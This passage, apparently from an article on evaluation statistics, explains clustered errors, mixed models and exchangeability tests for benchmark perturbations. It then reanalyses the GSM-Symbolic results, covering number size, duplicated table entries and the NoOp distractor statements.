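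A bootstrap that resamples whole templates, each with all 50 of its answers, gives a similar estimate without a formula. In the example, the resulting means have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Resampling single answers would give the misleading figure of 0.57 points. *evalci* resamples whole clusters for this reason.

These methods become unreliable when there are few templates, however many instantiations each has. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20, a test at the nominal 5% level gives a false alarm 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with up to 100 questions grouped into clusters in *Position*, a paper on error bars for small benchmarks. Clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in the smaller tests. A Bayesian method that gives each cluster its own solve probability,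 drawn from a beta distribution, was accurate at every size. The simulated data came from the same model, which favoured the Bayesian method, but that method generally did no worse than the standard intervals in further tests where its assumptions did not match the data.

A mixed model estimates the effect of a perturbation and the differences between templates together. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used this logistic version:

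log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × (0 for an original, 1 for a new version) + u

The term u is the template's random intercept, which makes all its versions easier or harder than average. In the model, these intercepts follow a normal distribution. The coefficient β₁ measures the change from original to new versions, and e^β₁ is the odds ratio. The same odds ratio means a different loss in percentage points for easy and hard templates. For example, an odds ratio of 0.67 would lower a solve probability of 60% to 50%, but one of 95% only to 92.7%.

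Fitting such a model can fail. A template that the AI model always solves has infinite log-odds, which no normal distribution can represent. Several of Długosz and colleagues' fits did not converge, so they refitted the statistical model to 2,000 bootstrap samples of templates. In several cases, statistical significance differed between the bootstrap and the single fit, including some where the single fit had produced no warning. Resampling templates also allows for a perturbation that affects some templates more than others, whereas a model with only a random intercept assumes the same shift in log-odds for every template.

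Mixed models came to this field from psychology and linguistics, where researchers had made the same mistake with words. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose a psychologist finds that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. Testing thousands of people would establish the difference for those 40 words, but not for nouns and verbs in general, because another 20 of each might give a different result. An analysis that treats the words as fixed ignores this uncertainty. Similarly, generating more instantiations of the same 100 templates doesn't show whether a result holds for other templates.

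*The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) tests whether language models share human illusions about time. Its 6,684 pairs of scenarios come from only 115 templates, so it clusters the models' standard errors by template. For the human participants, it fits a mixed model with random intercepts for both people and templates, since both are samples. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that paired tests and, under a stated assumption, clustered standard errors are special cases of one random-effects model.

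### One original set against 50 new ones

In a perturbation test, researchers compare the new versions with the original questions. There may be 50 new sets, but there is only one original set, and its score is as noisy as that of any other single set. If the originals have no advantage, the difference between the original score and the average of the new ones has a standard error of

√(0.1/100 + 0.1/5,000)

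The standard error of the difference between the original score and the new average is 3.2 points, almost all of it from the original set. It would be 4.5 points with one new set and still 3.2 with unlimited new sets. The difference has to exceed about 6 points to be significant at the 5% level.

The original score also varies by chance, which is easy to overlook when comparing it with the average of the new sets. Suppose the model scores 84% on the originals and averages 80% on the 50 new sets. The gap is 1.3 standard errors when the calculation includes the variation in both scores. Treating the original score as exact would make it nine standard errors, because the new average has a standard error of only 0.45 points. In this example, a test that treats the original score as exact would report a significant difference 78% of the time when the originals have no advantage.

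Pairing each original with all 50 of its new versions and treating the 5,000 pairs as independent in McNemar's test would give a standard error of 0.6 points, about a fifth of the correct value. *TEMPER* has the same counting problem. Miller's clustered formula avoids it when applied to the differences within each template.

At temperature 0, the original score of 84% is perfectly repeatable, and the model answers those 100 texts better than the average new set. This may be because the model memorised the originals, or because their particular numbers happen to be easier for it. More runs or more new versions cannot separate these explanations. More templates can help, because the luck averages out. With 1,000 templates of the same mix, the standard error would be 1.0 points, and a gap of 4 points would be convincing evidence against luck.

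### Ranking the original among its own versions

If the original question has no advantage, it is one more version of its template. Shuffling the labels on the original and its 50 new versions would then lose no information, because each of the 51 was equally likely to be the original. Statisticians call such items exchangeable, and exchangeability allows a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

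The researcher picks one of the 51 results at random from each template, as if it were the original, and adds up the 100 results. Repeating this thousands of times shows the range of scores the original set could have got by luck. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as high as the original set's actual score. In the example, an original score of 84% gives a p-value of about 0.13, and 87% gives about 0.02.

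A simpler version ranks the original set's score among the scores of all 51 sets. Its p-value cannot be below 1/51, or about 2%, even if the original score is far above the others.

Ranking the versions within each template works better when results are finer than right or wrong, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If the original is no easier or harder for the model than the other versions, it should be equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 51. Over 100 templates, its average rank should be 26, with a standard deviation of 1.5. An average rank of 20, counting from the highest probability, would be strong evidence that the model does better on the originals.

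All these tests assume that the original could have come from the same process as the new versions. *Excess Separability* (2026), which describes a method for detecting whether a model trained on benchmark questions, sets a strict standard. Without contamination, someone who saw only a question's text should do no better than chance at telling whether it was an original or a new one. Only randomly assigning questions to the two groups before training meets this standard exactly. Newly written questions that match the old ones meet it approximately, and templates meet it approximately at best.

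The most obvious way for a template to fail is by using the wrong range of numbers. If the original apple problem uses 14 and 10 but the template draws numbers from 100 to 500, the template could never have produced the original. The new versions also require harder arithmetic. ICLR Blogposts tested two small models on addition and found that accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. By its fitted curve, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy falls from about 95% with two-digit numbers to about 92% with three-digit ones. A word problem may need several such sums.

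Suppose larger numbers in the new versions lower the chance of solving each of the 40 uncertain templates from 60% to 50%. The originals would average 84% and the new versions 80%, even though the model had memorised nothing. With enough templates, the ranking test would detect that the originals are easier, but a researcher might mistake this for memorisation.

The original problem and its new versions can differ in difficulty even when the ranges include the original numbers. A person writing a problem may choose round numbers that make the arithmetic easy, while a program draws evenly from the whole range. Selection can also break the assumption. If researchers wrote templates only for originals that the model had solved, the example model would score 100% on the originals and 87.5% on new versions of the same templates, a drop of 12.5 points caused by selection alone.

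Researchers can check part of the assumption by ranking each original and its 50 new versions by the largest number they contain. If the originals rank near the bottom on average, the new versions have larger numbers. A model trained before the originals were published is again a useful control. If it also tends to score higher on the originals than on most of the new versions, that would suggest the originals are easier.

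No check can prove that the groups are exchangeable. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) acknowledges this limit in its own test, which compares a benchmark's published order with random reorderings. It advises benchmark builders to shuffle their questions before publication and say so, which makes the exchangeability assumption true by design. For templates, the equivalent would be to generate all 51 versions first and publish one at random as the "original".

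### Differences in both directions on eight tasks

Jo and Wilson compared original questions with reworded versions on eight tasks, including finding a rhyme, recommending a film and recognising sarcasm. They tested seven open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters at a temperature of 0.9. Each model answered every original question 20 times and also answered 20 reworded versions of it. The versions used formats chosen at random from about 150 human-checked formats per task, with any answer options reordered.

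The average score on the originals differed from the average on the reworded versions by up to 15 points, in both directions. On the rhyming task, one Llama model did better with the new formats, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model did better with the original. Jo and Wilson used both right and wrong answers, so selecting only solved questions cannot have caused the differences. Run-to-run noise is also too small to explain the largest differences. Its standard deviation is below 1 point even on the smallest task, which had 146 questions with 20 answers each.

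Memorisation would tend to raise scores on the originals, so differences in both directions fit better with formats that suit some models and not others. Averaging over hundreds of questions does not remove this effect, because the original questions in a task share a format. The 500 original rhyming questions therefore sample only one of the possible formats. Jo and Wilson make a similar point about benchmarks in general, where the wording of all the questions usually comes from the same people or procedure.

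Format also affected rankings. On the original questions in a task about causes and intentions, a smaller model beat a larger one in both the Qwen and Gemma families. On the reworded versions, the larger model did better in both families.

Jo and Wilson also report that results on single questions deviated from their average by 10 to 50 points across the 20 versions. This is weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording. Each version appears to have received one answer, scored 0 or 1. If so, the average deviation is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of versions the model got right. A question the model gets right half the time would show a deviation of 50 points even if the wording had no effect.

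A smaller experiment tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, on five AI-written rewordings of each question. The differences were roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Jo and Wilson treat these results as preliminary because they cover only two models and two tasks.

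## One reported drop under several analyses: GSM-Symbolic

GSM-Symbolic, the set of 100 mathematics templates described above, comes from one of the most widely discussed perturbation tests. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, published it in 2024 and concluded that language models may be matching patterns instead of reasoning. Other researchers have since reanalysed the published scores and rerun much of the experiment, with different results.

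### What the study found

Mirzadeh and colleagues based the templates on 100 questions picked at random from the GSM8K test set. They did not require that a model had already solved the questions, so the error caused by selecting only solved questions cannot explain their results. They then tested 25 models, nearly all at temperature 0, on the original questions and the 50 new sets.

For 22 of the 25 models, the average score on the 50 new sets was lower than the score on the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the models' training data. When they changed only the names, scores stayed close to those on the originals, but changing only the numbers lowered scores further. The names-only version is a rough neutral control, so this difference suggests that most of the drop comes from the numbers. Models would show this pattern if they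 had memorised the original answers or if they found the new numbers harder.

Another variant, NoOp, adds a statement that seems relevant but requires no operation. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

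| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

For several models, accuracy on NoOp hardly improved even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the distracting statement. Mirzadeh and colleagues took all these results as evidence that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

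### One model's drop under three analyses

Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, solved 88 of the 100 original questions. It averaged 82.1% on the 50 new sets, with a standard deviation of 3.38 points between sets. Whether chance could explain the 5.9-point drop depends on how the standard error is calculated.

| Analysis | Standard error | Drop in standard errors | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
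| One-sample t-test | 0.48 points | 12.3 | below 0.001 |
| Spread between sets | 3.41 points | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Unpaired binomial test | 3.86 points | 1.5 | 0.13 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which compares the average of the 50 new scores with the original score of 88, treated as a fixed number. The standard error is 3.38/√50, or 0.48 points, which leaves out the much larger uncertainty in the original score, since that score comes from a single set.

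The t-test can also make a trivial gain statistically significant. o1-mini scored 93% on the originals and averaged 94.5% on the new sets, with a standard deviation of 1.58 points. By the same calculation, its gain is 6.7 standard errors, although one or two more correct answers on the originals would have erased it.

The second analysis includes that uncertainty by treating the original set as one more set of the same kind. The standard error is then 3.38 × √(1 + 1/50), or 3.41 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about −0.8 to 12.6 points. A one-sided test for a drop would give a p-value just under 0.05.

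The binomial test treats the 100 original answers and the 5,000 new ones as independent draws with a single success rate, 82.2%. Its standard error is

√(0.822 × 0.178 × (1/100 + 1/5,000))

or 3.86 points. This is somewhat too large, because the formula ignores the fact that both scores come from the same templates.

The comparison based on the spread between sets fits the design best of the three. It gives some evidence of a drop for this model, but far less than the t-test seemed to. Comparing each original question with the new versions of its own template would be better still, but that requires the individual results, which are not in the published table.

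### The evidence from all 25 models

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalysed the published table in an ICLR Blogposts article. They applied Fisher's exact test, an exact form of the unpaired comparison, to each model. Three models (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) did significantly worse on the new questions, and one (Llama3-8b) did significantly better. The difference was not significant for the other 21.

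Most of those 21 models still scored lower on the new questions, and many small drops together can be evidence of a general decline. Ivanova and colleagues tested for a general decline with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the drops outweigh the gains. Because related models tend to make the same mistakes, the team tested only seven at a time, first the largest model from each family and then the smallest. The two-sided p-values were 0.047 for the large models and 0.078 for the small ones, which the team describes as weak evidence of a decline.

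Even seven unrelated models do not give fully independent results here, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions contain easy numbers, all seven models will do better on them than on the variants. The test can therefore suggest that the originals are easier for models in general, but not that the models memorised them.

The NoOp result is much clearer. Every model did significantly worse on NoOp than on the originals, and the joint test gave p = 0.016 for each group of seven. This is the lowest two-sided value possible with seven models (2/2⁷), and it arose because all seven scores fell in each group. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's 66-point drop is at least 15 standard errors under any of the three analyses above.

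Ivanova and colleagues also questioned the study's argument about harder questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores fell and varied more between sets when they added one or two conditions to the questions, and they took this as a sign that pattern matching had become harder. But the binomial variance, μ(1 − μ)/T, also grows as a score falls towards 50%, so some increase in variation was inevitable. This does not explain the full increase. With two added conditions, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 44.8% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, while sets of 100 independent questions should give at most about 5.0. One possible explanation is that the hardest sets contained fewer distinct questions.

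### Duplicated scores in the published table

Two of the four significant results probably come from errors in the table. The table lists several models both as a base model and as an "instruct" version, which has had further training to follow instructions. In five of these pairs, the two versions have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new sets, which is very unlikely to happen by chance over 5,000 answers.

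Three of the pairs also have identical scores on the originals. The original scores differ for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, so the change reported for one version of each model may have been calculated from one version's original score and the other's new score. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 25 models in 2026, which provides a check.

| Model | Originals, 2024 | New sets, 2024 | Originals, rerun | New sets, rerun |
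|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 50.0% | 25.6% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemma-7b-it (instruct) | 33.0% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama3-8b | 61.0% | 74.6% | 55.0% | 47.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 77.0% | 69.9% |

In the rerun, Gemma-7b's drop of 24.4 points almost disappeared, and Llama3-8b's gain of 13.6 points became a loss of 7.6 points. In all five pairs, the duplicated score is closer to the instruct version's rerun score than to the base model's, so the table probably repeats the instruct version's results in the base model's row.

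Without these two results, two models in the reanalysis by Ivanova and colleagues did significantly worse and none did better. Both drops reappeared in the rerun. Phi-2 fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 fell from 36.0% to 27.5%.

### The authors' reply

In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the binomial model is the wrong standard for reasoning. They give the example of a student who can solve every grade-school problem but no high-school problem. On a test with ten of each, the student always scores 50%. Modeling the score as 20 tosses of a fair coin would give the right average but predict variation that should not occur.

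The example is sound, and it agrees with the variance formula for templates, which also gives zero variation in such a case.

Mirzadeh and colleagues apply this idea to the version of the test that changes only names. A true reasoner that solved the original should always solve the renamed question, and one that failed the original should always fail the renamed question. In symbols,

P(right on the new version | right on the original) = 1
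P(right on the new version | wrong on the original) = 0

Gemma2-9b did not meet this standard, because it answered some questions correctly but got them wrong when the names in them were changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues report a similar pattern in other models.

The rerun by Długosz and colleagues also shows how inconsistent models are when both names and numbers change. For each model, they measured the share of templates on which it got all 51 versions (the original and 50 new ones) right or all 51 wrong. The share was 56% for the most consistent model, Gemma-2-27b-it, 33% for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and 10% for Gemma-7b. This measure is strict, since a model with a 99% chance of solving each version would still miss at least one of the 51 on 40% of templates. But 10% or 33% is far below an ideal reasoner's score, so the reply does establish that these models are inconsistent.

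It does not establish that changing the questions caused the failures. The chance of success on a new version, given success on the original, is a solved-only score, and it falls below 100% whenever a model makes random slips. The published spread for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct shows by how much. With 100 templates, the mean of p(1 − p) is about 100 × 0.0338², or 0.114. If the original is no different from any other version, the expected score on the questions the model solved is

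1 − 0.114/0.821 = 0.86

The expected score on the questions it failed is 0.114/0.179, or 64%. The model would miss both targets by a wide margin even if it had memorised nothing and the new versions were no harder. These figures come from sets where both the names and the numbers were changed. When only the names are changed, scores vary less between sets, so the expected score on solved questions would probably be higher.

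Researchers could use the existing 50 sets as a control by calculating how often a model that solves one new version of a template also solves another. If this rate is also about 86%, the original is like any other version. If it is higher, the originals probably have an advantage, which could come from memorisation or easier numbers.

The remaining disagreement is whether a slip counts as a failure of reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues distinguish choosing the right operations from carrying them out, which they regard as mechanical. People also miscopy numbers and forget to carry digits. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept this but believe such errors are very rare on grade-school problems, especially when people have paper to write on. They leave the choice of assumptions to the reader and acknowledge that they should have stated their own more clearly in the first version. On their definition,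 inconsistency is enough to show a lack of true reasoning. A claim that new numbers lower a model's score needs a comparison with the normal rate of slips.

### Rerunning 20 of the models

Długosz and colleagues used the mixed model and template bootstrap described earlier to analyse the individual answers from their rerun. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and none did significantly better. After a Holm–Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

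Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, one of the eight, scored 87.0% on the originals and 79.4% on the new sets, with a p-value of 0.013 before the correction and 0.25 after it. Its standard deviation between sets was 2.43 points, compared with 3.38 in 2024, so the comparison based on the spread would put this drop at 3.1 standard errors instead of 1.7. The two runs used nearly the same questions and prompts, but possibly different versions of the model. Such a large change shows how much the conclusion about one model can depend on a few answers.

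In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Długosz and colleagues emphasise that only eight models had a significant drop. The spread between sets puts the standard error for a typical model at about 3 points, so a test at the 5% level would detect a true loss of 5 points only about 40% of the time. If every model had lost 5 points, we would therefore expect roughly eight significant results. The rerun weakens the case against particular models but strengthens the evidence that these originals are easier than the new versions. The models again share the same 100 originals, so the 19 drops are not independent evidence.

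### Larger numbers in the new questions

The original questions may be easier partly because they contain smaller numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to the original values, but widened them to get enough valid versions of each template. They considered the increase in number size too small to matter.

Ivanova and colleagues found that the example template printed in GSM-Symbolic could never produce the original question. In that question, a child has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200. From tests of plain addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini-instruct would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, compared with 86.6% with ranges that include the original numbers. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall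 drop of 5.9 points. But the difference for Llama3-8b-instruct was only 0.8 points, and both estimates concern a single template.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. This small difference adds up because a problem takes several steps. If a typical solution had four equations and any error spoiled the answer, the difference would lower the score by about 2.3 points. The model's score fell by 7.9 points in total, so arithmetic errors could explain part of the drop but not most of it.

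Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in all the questions and confirmed that they tend to be larger in the new versions. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 12 percentage points. To measure the effect on accuracy, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so that making one number ten times larger adds 1 to the total, and included this total in the mixed model.

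With number size included, four of the eight drops were no longer significant.

| Model | Odds ratio, new against original | p | Odds ratio allowing for number size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | below 0.001 | 0.31 | below 0.001 |
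| Gemma-2-9b | 0.43 | 0.024 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 | 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.046 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no drop. On the log-odds scale, number size accounts for about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and less than a fifth for Gemma-2b. Gemma-2b's p-value rose above 0.05 mainly because it was already close, so a drop can lose significance even when number size explains little of it. Larger numbers seem to cause a substantial part of the drop for some models and little of it for others.

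### Retesting the models with the largest drops

Długosz and colleagues also tried four other prompts on the eight models with significant drops. They changed the wording or layout of the worked examples in two of the prompts, and in the other two they asked for a short Python program, so that a computer did the arithmetic.

| Prompt | Average drop for the eight models |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 9.2 points |
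| Reworded examples | 4.0 points |
| Reworded examples with a fixed structure | 3.2 points |
| Simple program | −0.4 points |
| Program with a fixed structure | 1.3 points |

Phi-2's results are the best evidence that arithmetic matters. The model lost 20.3 points with the original prompt and 17.0 with the structured examples, but gained 3.6 when it wrote a simple program. Large numbers also no longer predicted its errors when it wrote programs. Długosz and colleagues conclude that Phi-2 mainly has trouble calculating with larger numbers.

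Their explanation for Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B is less secure. Both models had significant drops only with the original prompt, and number size did not explain these drops. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. But they chose the eight models for having significant drops under that prompt. Chance probably exaggerated some of those drops, and regression to the mean would shrink them under any new prompt. The average drop across all 20 models was 5.3 points with the original prompt, so a fall from 9.2 to about 4 points is not surprising. Running the other 12 models with the new prompts would show how much of the change comes from the prompts.

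### Irrelevant statements in 2026

Noise and number size cannot explain the NoOp result. NoOp adds supposedly irrelevant statements to the GSM-Symbolic templates, so its scores can be compared directly with those on the 50 new sets, without using the original questions. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 82.1% on the new sets and 22.4% on NoOp. The main doubt is whether the added statements are irrelevant.

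A retest in March 2026 examined this with GPT-4o, which was in the 2024 study, and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting statements for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. On these, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

The researchers then asked another model, GPT-5.5, whether a reasonable solver might use each added statement in the calculation. It rated only 117 of the 945 statements as irrelevant. One of these was a discount for buying at least 50 items, in a question about a smaller purchase. The rest included a remark that three of a player's baskets were later ruled to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total. On the 117 questions with irrelevant statements, the three models' drops were between 0 and 2 points, and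 none was distinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o also had no clear drop on the filtered questions, so the better results come mainly from the choice of questions rather than from progress since 2024. Many statements in the unfiltered set were ambiguous, and a model that used them may have been making a sensible guess about what the question meant. The same could be true of some, but not all, of the original NoOp questions. In one, the prices are explicitly current, yet o1-preview reduced them by 10% because the question mentioned that they had been lower the year before.

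The filter also introduces selection, because a language model classified which statements were irrelevant. It may have rejected some because they mislead language models, even though people would ignore them. A second model, given the same statements, kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the two models' classifications agreed only modestly. The drops were still indistinguishable from zero with the larger selection, but human judges would provide a better check. A test with 117 questions could also miss a loss of a few points, though not one as large as the 32 points that GPT-4o lost in 2024.
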